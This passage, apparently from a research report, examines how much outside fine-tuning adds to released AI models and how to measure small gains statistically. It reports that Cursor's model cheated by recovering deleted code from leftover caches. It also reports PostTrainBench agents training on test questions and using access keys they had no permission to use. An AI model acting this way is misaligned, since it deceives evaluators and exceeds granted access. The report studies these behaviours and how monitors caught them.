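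Such tasks give a model ways to cheat. In one case the model found a leftover cache from a type-checking tool and worked out its format to recover the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor used monitoring agents to find these cases. An outside team with fewer people to watch the training could easily end up with a model that gets better at finding leftovers, which would raise its training score without much improvement in its coding.

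Cursor also addressed a weakness of rewards that arrive only at the end. If an agent takes several hundred steps and calls a nonexistent tool in one of them, the mistake hardly affects its final reward. Cursor inserted a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, which changed the model's probabilities for the next step. It then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the hint.

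The successor also did better on public tests. It scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, according to The Decoder, 6 points above Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the outside testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 63 on a combined index of coding agents, against 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for GPT-5.5, each running in its own developer's product. So an outside company had brought an older open model close to the best closed models of the time, on an index the company did not control.

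Moonshot had also improved its models in the meantime. In a July comparison by Pan and colleagues, Composer 2.5 was 3.3 points ahead of Kimi K2.7 Code on Terminal-Bench 2.1, 1.9 behind on SWE-Bench Multilingual and 4.5 behind on FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition, which made the comparison, competes with Cursor and measured a much lower Multilingual score for Composer 2.5 than Cursor did. But if the comparison is roughly right, Moonshot's next releases had already added about as much as Cursor's retraining. Outside training may show what a model's successor will be able to do more than it gives outsiders a permanent advantage.

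### GPT-5 and GPU kernels

Outsiders cannot download GPT-5, but OpenAI has let some customers train its models through a reinforcement fine-tuning service. At a 2025 conference in New York, OpenAI's Will Hang and Wenjie Zi presented a version for agents that use tools. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI at QCon AI NYC*, they said customers had seen better planning, fewer very long trajectories and, in some cases, several tool calls made at once. These are OpenAI's general claims about its own product, and they concern speed and cost as much as ability.

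Makora has published scores from training GPT-5 to write kernels, the small programs that run computations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026, *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*). A good kernel can be much faster than a merely correct one, but few people can write good kernels, and companies keep most of the best examples to themselves. Tehrani and colleagues compare a collection of 96 million samples of Python code with one of about 18,000 for kernels. Because developers have much less to train on for kernels than for ordinary programming, an outsider with a good automatic check has a better chance of improving a model.

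The team asked for kernels in the programming language Triton. Any kernel that failed to compile or gave wrong results earned zero. A correct one earned

R = 1 / (1 + e^−(1 + s − 1.8))

where s is its speed relative to the code that a standard compiler, TorchInductor, produces for the same problem. A correct kernel that is as fast as the compiler's earns about 0.55, and one that is twice as fast earns 0.77. Even an extremely slow one earns 0.31. The reward therefore put more weight on getting a kernel right than on making it fast.

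On 264 test problems, with one attempt at each, the share of correct kernels rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, and the share that beat the compiler rose from 14.8% to 21.8%. Average speed rose from 0.73 to 0.81 of the compiler's, so the typical correct kernel was still slower than what a programmer would get automatically. The team also had to guard against solutions that only appeared to do the work, such as those that copied the output of the standard routine or defined a kernel that the program never ran. To catch these, it used a program that traces which code will run and a second copy of GPT-5 as a judge.

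A gain of 33 points on a model as strong as GPT-5 is hard to reconcile with the idea that in-house training leaves little to gain. But Tehrani and colleagues did not use tools during training, and the model gives a single answer in the main comparison. The experiment shows that GPT-5 could still improve a lot at a specialised kind of programming, but it tests little of what makes an agent good at long tasks.

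Makora's best figures come from MakoraGenerate, an agent that produces many candidate kernels, tests them and builds on the fastest. Using the trained model, it solved up to 97.4% of the problems and beat the compiler on 72.9%. But Tehrani and colleagues give no score for the untuned GPT-5 in the same agent, so it is unclear how much the training contributed. Without the agent, the trained model rose from 77.0% to 91.3% when it had three attempts and tools for testing and looking up kernels. The untuned model would surely have benefited from the same help, which might have made the 33-point difference much smaller.

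GPT-5's existing ability was also essential. Tehrani and colleagues tried RL on Qwen models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, but the reward soon stopped rising, apparently because those models could write working kernels for only a limited number of problems. Strong models can gain more from RL than weak ones because they succeed often enough to learn. Chen and colleagues concluded the reverse from imitation training in 2023.

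The most useful result for evaluators is a smaller comparison on part of the test set. The untuned GPT-5 wrote correct kernels for 36.1% of the problems. Training on 100 problems drawn at random from the team's collection raised this to 41.0%, and training on 1,000 raised it to 58.4%. Training on 100 problems from the same benchmark as the test, but not in the test set, raised it to 56.6%. An evaluator using the same model and 100 training problems could therefore have reported a gain of about 5 points or about 20, depending on where the problems came from.

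## Why similar training efforts give different gains

Four things could explain why some teams gain 20 points and others gain almost nothing: the starting model, the training method, the team's resources and the choice of training tasks, which mattered so much for Makora. Experiments that compare starting models give mixed results, although arguments about in-house training usually emphasize the starting model. Changing the training method while keeping the model and tasks fixed has moved scores by nine points or more.

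### One recipe on different starting models

If developers' own training uses up the gains available from fine-tuning, a recipe that works on several models should improve the strongest one least. Few teams have published results for the same recipe on several models, and those results cover only open models with up to 35 billion parameters.

*Cowork-Gym* (Zou, Chen et al., 2026) describes how Alibaba created 64,888 practice environments for office work, programming and similar jobs. In some of them, a simulated user changes the instructions or replaces a file while the agent is working. The team trained three Qwen models by SFT on 17,312 trajectories and then by RL in 2,873 environments, and tested them on six benchmarks. The 9B model started with the lowest average score, 36.3, and gained the most, 8.7 points. But the 27B model gained more than the 35B model (6.4 points compared with 4.1),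 even though it started higher (54.8 compared with 52.5).

The averages don't show that different models gained the most on different tests. On Workspace-Bench, which involves large collections of files, the 9B model gained 14.6 points and the other two gained less than 2 each. On ClawEval and ClawMark, the 27B model started with the highest score and also gained the most (12.0 and 10.2 points). Zou and colleagues suggest that the same data fixes different weaknesses in different models.

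*NINJA* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the effect of prior agent training. Its agents find the code that a bug fix must change. One agent picks promising files, and others read the functions in those files and report back. The team gave the same training to Qwen3-14B, a general model, and to Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, which Alibaba had already trained to work as a coding agent. Both gained 11.3 points at finding the right files. At finding the right functions, the coding model gained 6.2 points and the general model only 1.5, even though the coding model had started 21 points higher. This shows that prior agent training need not make later gains smaller, but it doesn't show that such training makes them larger, because the two models also differ in size and design.

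*AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) and *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) add comparisons from two SFT experiments on small Qwen models. In the table, BrowseComp tests agents on difficult web searches, and Doc2Repo requires them to build a whole software project. Scores are out of 100, and gains are in points.

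| Source and method | Test | Weaker start | Gain | Stronger start | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues, SFT and RL | Six benchmarks | 36.3 (9B) | 8.7 | 54.8 (27B) | 6.4 |
| Zou and colleagues, SFT and RL | Six benchmarks | 52.5 (35B) | 4.1 | 54.8 (27B) | 6.4 |
| Fang and colleagues, SFT and RL | Finding files | 72.0 (14B) | 11.3 | 79.3 (30B) | 11.3 |
| Fang and colleagues, SFT and RL | Finding functions | 50.3 (14B) | 1.5 | 71.1 (30B) | 6.2 |
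| Chen, Sun and colleagues, plain SFT | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 15.7 (4B) | 6.7 | 25.5 (9B) | 1.1 |
| Chen, Sun and colleagues, plain SFT | BrowseComp | 33.7 (4B) | 9.6 | 35.5 (9B) | 11.4 |
| Chen, Sun and colleagues, plain SFT | Doc2Repo | 21.4 (4B) | 10.9 | 33.4 (9B) | 2.6 |
| Chen, Sun and colleagues, better demonstrations | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 15.7 (4B) | 12.4 | 25.5 (9B) | 10.1 |
| Chen, Sun and colleagues, better demonstrations | BrowseComp | 33.7 (4B) | 12.4 | 35.5 (9B) | 16.0 |
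| Chen, Sun and colleagues, better demonstrations | Doc2Repo | 21.4 (4B) | 12.3 | 33.4 (9B) | 7.4 |
| Li and colleagues, plain SFT | Part of SWE-bench Lite | 20.2 (4B) | 14.6 | 60.7 (4B) | 5.6 |

The model with the higher starting score gained less in six of the eleven comparisons, more in four and the same in one. Some of these comparisons share models, and in the last row the weaker model trained on five times as many trajectories. Gains therefore tend to shrink as the starting score rises, but the pattern is too weak to predict a small gain on a particular test from a high starting score.

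Gains differ partly because they are measured in percentage points. Suppose training multiplies a model's odds of success by 1.65. A success rate of 50% then rises to 62%, but 90% rises only to 94%, and 5% only to 8%. When success rates are low, a stronger model can therefore easily gain more points than a weaker one. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao et al., 2026) trained two models on the same 8,100 trajectories and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Qwen3-8B ended at 10.5%, so it gained at most 10.5 points. Qwen3-32B rose from about 3.5% to 20.6%, a gain of about 17 points.

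Gains can also shrink because the help stays the same while the model improves. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to check each step an agent proposes and rewrite the unproductive ones. This raised the average score of a 4B agent by 13.3 points, a 9B agent by 9.6 and a 35B agent by 6.6. It added 8.6 points in web search for the stronger Qwen3.5-Plus, but little in programming or command-line work. Sun and colleagues think the separate model was probably too weak to help that agent more. Similarly, when the demonstrations used in training come from a teacher model that is hardly better than the student, a small gain may reflect the teacher's limits more than the student's.

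### What imitation adds to a trained agent

Imitation supplied nearly all of the gain when Song and colleagues trained a model that could barely work as an agent, but RL supplied most of the gain for the coding model that Fang and colleagues trained. SFT on successful trajectories from Claude Haiku 4.5 added 3.0 points at finding files and 0.7 at finding functions, and RL then added 8.3 and 5.5. SFT also prepared the model for RL. Without it, RL reached 84.8% on files instead of 90.6% and made the model slightly worse at finding functions. An evaluator who could use only SFT would have measured a small fraction of this model's possible gain.

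SFT can also damage skills a model already has. The model copies the teacher's incidental phrases and habits along with its solutions, and a trained agent loses some of its own way of working as a result. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,000 software-repair trajectories and gave it three attempts at each test problem. It solved 59 of 89 repair tasks, up from 54. But its correct answers fell from 151 to 133 out of 198 on graduate-level science questions, from 111 to 100 out of 200 on tool calling, and from 60 to 48 out of 120 on programming exercises. A slightly older model did much worse, with its tool-calling score falling from 102 to 48. An evaluator who trained on one kind of agent task and tested on another could easily measure a loss and wrongly conclude that the model had no room to improve.

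An obvious remedy is to penalise the model for departing from its original predictions. In this experiment the penalty reduced the departure by about 40% but did not restore the lost abilities. Li and colleagues did better with a method called PG-SFT, which varies the strength of imitation from turn to turn. A frozen copy of the original model scores each demonstrated turn twice, the second time with a hint that reveals the action the teacher took. The weight of turn k is

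αₖ = Σₜ max(sₜ − bₜ, 0) / Σₜ (1 − bₜ)

where bₜ is the probability of the teacher's token t without the hint and sₜ its probability with the hint. If every token in a turn has a probability of 0.6 without the hint and 0.7 with it, the weight is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. The training target for each token is then one quarter the teacher's token and three quarters the original model's own prediction. Turns that follow naturally from the chosen action get more weight, and turns that remain surprising even after the hint get less.

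PG-SFT also solved 59 of the 89 tasks, and it left the other three scores within one correct answer of the original. When the team applied PG-SFT's average weight, 0.35, to every turn, the model solved only 50. Another published method, which puts the most weight on tokens the model already considers likely, solved 40, which is 14 fewer than the untrained model. Training on the same trajectories therefore produced results ranging from a loss of about 16 percentage points to a gain of about 6. With so few tasks and training runs, chance could explain a difference of five tasks, but it is hard to explain a spread of 19 by chance.

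#### Why a weaker agent can be a better teacher

Yang and colleagues tested whether the strongest agent provides the best demonstrations for training, comparing four teachers on 8,100 command-line tasks that all four had solved. They kept the students, the number of trajectories and the scaffold the same for each teacher. All figures are percentages, and the third column is explained below.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Actions after a relevant look | Qwen3-8B after training | Qwen3-32B after training |
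|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 7.3 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.5 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 13.4 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

For both students, the strongest agent was the worst teacher and the weakest was the best. Yang and colleagues attribute this to how much of the teacher's work is visible in its trajectories. Claude finished in 3.8 turns on average, while DeepSeek took 7.3, largely because it kept looking at files and checking the effects of its actions. The third column gives the share of a teacher's actions that came after it had inspected the relevant file or folder. A strong agent can often guess what a file contains and edit it without looking, but a student that copies the edit without being able to make the guess will often get it wrong.

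The team ruled out some simpler explanations. DeepSeek's trajectories contain more errors and recoveries, but DeepSeek was still the best teacher on 1,700 tasks where no teacher's trajectory contained an error message. Longer solutions to the same task did not teach better than shorter ones. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 17.2% when the team hid the inspection steps that came before related actions, but only to 19.1% when it hid the same number of steps at random. The larger student also learned from failed attempts. It reached 16.1% after training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failures, slightly more than after 8,100 of Claude's successes, but the smaller student reached only 3.5%.

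These students were far weaker than any of their teachers, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has fewer than a hundred tasks, so the smaller differences may not hold up. The main result still matters for evaluators because a strong teacher's compact solutions may partly explain why OpenAI's SFT on successful attempts by a precursor of o3 did not improve gpt-oss.

#### Showing the agent how to recover

A full demonstration by the teacher also never shows the situations that the student's own mistakes create. If the student misreads an error message in step 6, everything after that is unfamiliar, because the teacher never made that mistake. On-policy training addresses this by starting from the student's own attempts. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), by researchers at Stanford and New York University, tests a version in which the student starts a task, the teacher takes over at a random point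 for only a few steps, and the student trains on those steps.

For command-line tasks, the team first trained Qwen3-8B on 1,520 full demonstrations. Adding three-step continuations on 760 of the same tasks raised the score by 7.7 points. The resulting model scored 5.4 points higher than the best model trained only on full demonstrations, even though those models were trained on up to 15,209 of them. The teacher's work also cost 83% less. Training on one-step continuations gave a score 7.8 points lower than training on three-step ones, probably because a single step is too short to show a recovery. On a question-answering test, RL cost four to six times as much to reach the same accuracy. All the students were small (0.5 to 8 billion parameters), but the argument should apply at least as well to a strong agent, whose remaining failures are less likely to resemble anything in a clean demonstration.

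#### Gains that plain imitation misses

Chen, Sun and colleagues show how much the quality of demonstrations can change a measured gain. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 demonstrations, all successful trajectories from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 25.5% to 26.6%. When they changed only how they produced and selected the demonstrations, keeping the same teacher, task pool, number of demonstrations and training settings, the score reached 35.6%.

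An AI agent reads the teacher's trajectories, looks for bad habits and writes short instructions to correct them. The teacher then retries the tasks with these instructions in its prompt, and the student trains on the results. In one task, the teacher had to repair a program that sometimes froze. Without the instructions, it tested its repair only with four parallel workers. With them, it also tested with one, two and eight. Both attempts pass, so a filter that keeps every success keeps both, but only the second shows the student how to check its work thoroughly. Surge's RL had taught Kimi much the same habit of checking.

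The 35.6% is slightly inflated because it comes from the best of five rounds, picked by score on the same benchmark. But the 9B model beat plain SFT in every round on all three benchmarks, so picking the best round can't explain the whole difference.

Leaving out unsuitable demonstrations can matter as much as improving them. Zou and colleagues found that SFT on their full set of valid trajectories did not change the 9B model's ClawMark score of 32.7. Training on the 70% that remained after they removed the trajectories most or least predictable to the model raised the score to 40.1.

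The best frontier models have no stronger model to learn from, but they can be trained on their own successful attempts. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on those of its attempts that passed a check, and it gained 2.3 points on BrowseComp, 3.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 3.3 on Doc2Repo. When the helper model first rewrote unproductive steps in those attempts, the gains were between 4.5 and 6.4 points. The gain again nearly doubled when only the demonstrations changed, but because they trained only one starting model, the results are little evidence on whether better-trained agents gain less.

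### When every attempt earns the same reward

RL lets a model learn from its own attempts, which avoids the mismatch with a teacher, but a group of attempts that all earn the same reward teaches it nothing. With a pass-or-fail reward, a success rate of q and G attempts, the probability of this is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

With q = 0.1 and G = 8, the first term is negligible and the second is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The team pays for all eight attempts either way.

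Groups with mixed results are also less informative when q is close to 0 or 1. In the date-library example, the push on the agent's decision was 0.1875, the variance of the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average push in a group of G attempts is q(1 − q)(G − 1)/G, before any rescaling.

| Success rate q | Uninformative groups, G = 8 | Uninformative groups, G = 16 | Average push, G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
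| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 0.009 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.079 |
| 30% or 70% | 6% | 0.3% | 0.184 |
| 50% | 0.8% | Under 0.01% | 0.219 |

A task that the model solves half the time gives about 25 times as much training signal as one it solves 1% of the time. Making more attempts at each task hardly helps. At a 10% success rate, going from 8 to 16 attempts per group reduces the share of groups that give no signal, because every attempt has the same result, from 43% to 19%. But each group then requires twice as many attempts, and the average signal rises only from 0.079 to 0.084.

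The average score on a set of tasks can hide this problem. A model that scores 50% may solve half of the tasks every time and the other half never, so RL with a pass-or-fail reward has nothing to learn from. OpenAI's 264 training challenges for gpt-oss may have had a milder form of this problem, because they were easier than the professional challenges the team hoped to improve on.

Partial credit can leave fewer groups uninformative. Suppose a task has five checks and the model passes each independently with probability 0.63. It passes all five only about 10% of the time, so a pass-or-fail reward would waste 43% of the groups. If the reward is the number of checks passed, a group is uninformative only when all eight attempts pass the same number, which happens about 0.02% of the time. The benefit is usually smaller because real checks are not independent, and there would be no benefit if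 they always passed or failed together. For example, an agent that never writes the required file fails every check.

Partial credit can also teach a model the wrong behavior if the easy parts of a task earn most of the reward. Zou and colleagues reduce this risk by combining two scores between 0 and 1, one from a program that checks the files and one from a language model that judges the content. They raise each score to a fractional power and multiply the results. A well-formatted report with poor content might score 0.9 and 0.1. An ordinary average would give it 0.5, but this method, with equal weights, gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.3. The team still discards any group whose rewards are all equal.

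A pass-or-fail reward can work well when tasks are neither too easy nor too hard. *ThinkingBox* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how Microsoft trained agents with rewards based on the state of a system after they finish a task. According to SnipVote's *Turning Database Grading into RL Rewards* (2026), an automated digest of the results, this raised Qwen3.8-27B's average success rate from 51.7% to 60.8%. The number of tasks it solved on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107, so it became much more reliable at some tasks. A starting success rate near 50% suits this kind of training, unless it comes from a mixture of very easy and impossible tasks.

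### Compute, data and staff

A larger budget should help, but across published efforts the gain does not simply follow the amount of compute.

| Effort | Starting model | Training material | Compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-4B | 1,000 trajectories | 2 workstation graphics processors | 5.6 points on part of SWE-bench Lite |
| RadixArk | Qwen3.8-27B | 1,200 RL tasks | 144 processors for 18 days | 6.4 points on Terminal-Bench 4.1 |
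| OpenAI | gpt-oss-120b | 264 security challenges | Modelled on a seven-figure budget | No clear gain on professional challenges |
| Surge AI | Kimi K2.7 Code | 1,700 RL tasks | 64 processors | 7.0 points on average |
| Xiaomi, in-house | MiMo-V2.6-Pro before RL | 1,568 tasks per update | $2.6 million | 14 points on DeepSWE |

OpenAI had by far the fewest RL tasks and saw the least improvement. The tests and starting models differ too much for a proper comparison, but this result fits the calculation above, in which extra compute adds little without enough tasks of the right difficulty.

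Compute still limits which models a team can train. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of about 20 of the H200 processors that Surge used, and training would need more memory on top of that.

Teams rarely publish how many people worked on a project, but author counts suggest that building environments takes more people than running the training. Surge's paper has three authors, Li and colleagues' paper has four, and *Cowork-Gym* has 21. The number of people needed to build environments may be falling. In *Cowork-Gym*, AI agents wrote the tasks and tests, tried them out and repaired the faulty ones. Only 32% of the resulting 77,729 trajectories passed the quality checks, but Alibaba has published the dataset, so another team can start from it.

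### Which models outsiders can train

In late 2026, outside evaluators can train open models such as Kimi K3 by any method they can afford. Their access to closed models is more limited and less dependable. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. Google and Amazon have offered managed fine-tuning for Gemini and Claude, but with such services the provider decides which models customers can train and how.

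Several of the better alternatives to plain SFT need more than a way to upload examples. PG-SFT needs the original model's full probabilities for every token, and RL needs a service that runs attempts, scores them and updates the weights. Short teacher continuations need less, because the evaluator only has to run the student, let a teacher take over and upload the resulting text. An evaluator who can do only SFT on a closed model should probably try this method before concluding that the model has little to gain.

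Unless a developer grants special access, outsiders need open models to properly measure how much their fine-tuning still adds. The strongest closed models may have had more in-house training, so results from open models may not apply to them.

### AI agents that run the training

Fine-tuning also takes skilled labour, and AI agents can now do part of it. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, one H100 processor and ten hours to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The agents had internet access but no starter code or training data. They worked on 28 combinations of four models, each with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks.

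In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 trained a version of Google's Gemma to write short Python functions. Its first attempt used 203,178 examples and ran out of time after nearly six hours. It cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed a missing configuration file, and then trained again on 30,000. Gemma's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and Claude's usage cost $4.62.

The best agent in that paper, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the untrained models and 51.1% for the versions their developers released. Showing the untrained models a few solved examples raised their average to 18.1%, so most of the agent's improvement was not hard to get. Agents improved quickly, though. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored only 9.9%, and the best agent in the later conference version of *PostTrainBench* scored 27.9%.

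Agents did best on narrow goals with a clear score. One agent raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own release. An evaluator's goal is often just as narrow, such as measuring how well a model can attack a network, so the low overall average probably understates how useful the agents could be.

They are also cheap. Running Claude Opus 4.6 on all 28 combinations cost $600 to $750 in usage fees and up to $840 for processors, or a little over $50 per trained model. But some agents broke the rules by training on the test questions, submitting a model that somebody else had already fine-tuned, or using access keys they had found but had no permission to use. Rank and colleagues used another language model to look for such cases and replaced their scores with the untrained model's score. Without this check, an evaluator could mistake higher scores from training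 on the test questions for a large residual gain.

PostTrainBench covers small pretrained models, so it doesn't show whether an agent could improve a released model that already works well. *AutoMaster* is closer to that situation and uses a much newer agent, GPT-6 Astra. The agent read the trajectories, wrote the teacher's instructions, chose the demonstrations and decided what to change in each of up to five rounds. This process gained nine points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 that plain SFT had not. People still built the systems that ran the attempts, trained the students and scored them. The students had only 4 and 9 billion parameters.

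## How to measure a small gain

*AutoMaster*'s nine-point gain over plain SFT on Terminal-Bench 2.1 amounts to about eight of the test's 89 tasks. With gains this small, a lucky run or a badly configured baseline can change the result by as much as the training did. The same improvement can also look large or trivial depending on the unit used to report it.

### How many tasks it takes

In METR's experiment with GPT-4, the score rose from 30% to 38% on 195 tasks. If the two sets of attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, would be

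√(0.30 × 0.70 / 195 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 195) = 0.048

or 4.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 17.4. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 13 points. If the true gain were 8 points, an experiment like this would detect it only about 39% of the time.

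The evaluator can do better by comparing the models task by task, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Some tasks are easy for both models and some are too hard for both, and these drop out of a paired comparison. Suppose the outcomes differ on 20% of the tasks, with 14% newly solved and 6% newly failed. The standard error is then

√((0.20 − 0.08²) / 195) = 0.032

and the same 8-point gain is about 2.5 standard errors, which is significant. An experiment of this kind would detect a true 8-point gain about 72% of the time, and 80% power requires 8.8 points.

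This simplifies what METR did. It divided its tasks into 12 families with different weights, and if a family had fewer than ten tasks, it ran each of them three times. The unequal weights alone make the suite about as informative as 150 equally weighted tasks, although the repeated runs recover some of the lost information. Tasks in the same family also tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information than an unrelated task would. On one reading test, Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error. Software benchmarks may have the same problem, since the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro come from only 11 projects.

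A paired analysis would probably have given Surge a narrower interval. Mehta and colleagues treated their two SWE-Bench Pro runs as independent and got an interval that just includes zero (−0.2 to 9.7 points). They note that this is conservative if the two models tend to solve the same tasks. By the formula above, a paired analysis would have found the gain significant if the models' outcomes differed on no more than about 44% of the tasks. With those scores, they would differ on 47% if the two sets of results were unrelated, so the evidence for a gain is very likely stronger than the published interval suggests, at least if the model improved by similar amounts across the 11 projects.

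### Identical runs with different scores

An agent can also solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, running each configuration ten times. Within each configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. In one case, two runs had the same first 93 tokens of reasoning, then diverged over a slight difference in wording. One run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole folder and succeeded.

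The median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. On 500 tasks, that implies that two runs of the same agent disagree on about 22% of the tasks, so the 20% assumed above would be optimistic for an agent this inconsistent. Several attempts per task reduce the problem. In Miller's formula, the squared standard error of a paired gain is

(ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / n

where n is the number of tasks and K is the number of attempts each model makes at each task. The terms σ₁² and σ₂² measure how random each model's result is on a given task, and ω² measures how much the true gain varies from task to task. Miller works through a case with 198 questions, ω² = 1/9 and both σ² terms equal to 1/6. Going from one attempt to ten reduces the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited attempts would only reduce it to 6.6, because ω² remains, and beyond that the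 evaluator needs more tasks.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs of each agent, and a 1-point gain about 36. These figures apply only to the benchmark's 500 tasks. A claim about similar tasks in general must also account for ω², the variance across tasks in the true score difference between the two agents. With Miller's value for ω², the smallest detectable gain would be about 4 points, however many times the agents ran.

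Training is also partly random. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) notes that variation between training runs made reported improvements in deep reinforcement learning hard to interpret. If the gain varied between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error in the paired example would rise from 3.2 to about 4.4. More attempts at the test tasks would not reduce this added error, because they would all use the same trained model.

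A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the gain is small. To claim that training adds less than 5 points, a team needs the upper end of its confidence interval to be below 5. If the true gain is zero and outcomes differ on 20% of tasks, the team needs about 630 paired tasks for an 80% chance of meeting that standard. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that sets such bounds in advance and first compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is known to be zero. That check is worth copying because the paper cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

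### Points, gaps and odds

Percentage points are easy to understand, but they depend on where the model started. One alternative is the share of the remaining gap that the training closed, (S(tuned) − S(released)) / (100 − S(released)). Another is the change in log-odds. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm, so the change is

ln(p_tuned / (1 − p_tuned)) − ln(p_released / (1 − p_released))

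The table applies all three measures to the GPT-4 experiment and to Surge's training of Kimi K2.7 Code.

| Comparison | Scores (%) | Gain in points | Share of gap closed | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's post-training | 5 to 30 | 25 | 26% | 2.10 |
| GPT-4, METR's additions | 30 to 38 | 8 | 11% | 0.36 |
| Kimi, SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1 to 64.8 | 4.7 | 12% | 0.20 |
| Kimi, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4 to 82.0 | 14.6 | 45% | 0.79 |
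| Kimi, Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4 to 12.1 | 10.7 | 11% | 2.27 |
| Kimi, Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0 to 7.6 | 7.6 | 8% | Undefined |

OpenAI's contribution to GPT-4 was about three times METR's in points and almost six times in log-odds. The choice of measure can even change which of two gains is larger. Surge's gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was larger than its gain on Terminal-Bench 3 in points and in share of the gap closed, but much smaller in log-odds.

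Percentage-point gains can mislead when success rates are near 0% or 100%. A moderate improvement there can change the outcome on only a few tasks, so the same change in the odds adds far fewer points than it does near 50%. The choice of tasks also affects how large a gain looks. METR tried to choose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard to be informative, and included some task families only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had succeeded at least once. It warned that this could exaggerate the differences between agents at that level.

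The alternatives also have problems. The untuned model solved only one task on Terminal-Bench 3, and if it had solved two, the log-odds change would have been 1.6 instead of 2.27. The share of the gap closed assumes that a perfect score is possible, but METR (2026) points out that broken or unfair tasks could limit a benchmark's top score to 98%. A model that went from 95% to 97% on such a test would have closed 40% of the apparent gap but two thirds of the real one.

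Log-odds are probably the best of the three measures for comparing gains on different tests, as long as both models solve a fair number of tasks. But an evaluator setting a safety margin needs points, because a threshold such as "half of a set of dangerous tasks" is a score.

### Translating a gain into compute or task length

These scales don't measure how much a gain matters. Epoch AI proposed measuring this with the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. The evaluator tests a model trained with compute C before and after the enhancement, then estimates the compute C′ at which an unenhanced model would match the enhanced score. The gain is C′/C. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points in a model family, an 8-point improvement is a compute-equivalent gain of 10^0.8, or about 6.3.

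The estimate requires other models from the same family, and often it gives only a lower bound. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the much larger GPT-3 on several tests, although GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute. Toolformer's gain on those tests was therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The gain also varies widely between tests. OpenAI's early training of GPT-3 to follow instructions was equivalent to a more than 3,900-fold increase in training compute on instruction following, but it gave no gain on many standard language tests. Epoch AI did not have high confidence in its individual estimates. The calculation would be harder for a current agent because it would require models of several sizes with comparable in-house agent training, and developers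 rarely release such a series.

METR's time horizon translates a score into task length. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled people first do most of the tasks so that METR knows how long each one takes. METR then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success, and training that doubles the odds on every task also doubles the horizon. The suite runs from very short to very long tasks, so most agents will find some of intermediate difficulty, and the horizon itself has no upper limit.

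The suite limits what METR can measure. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its suite at the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

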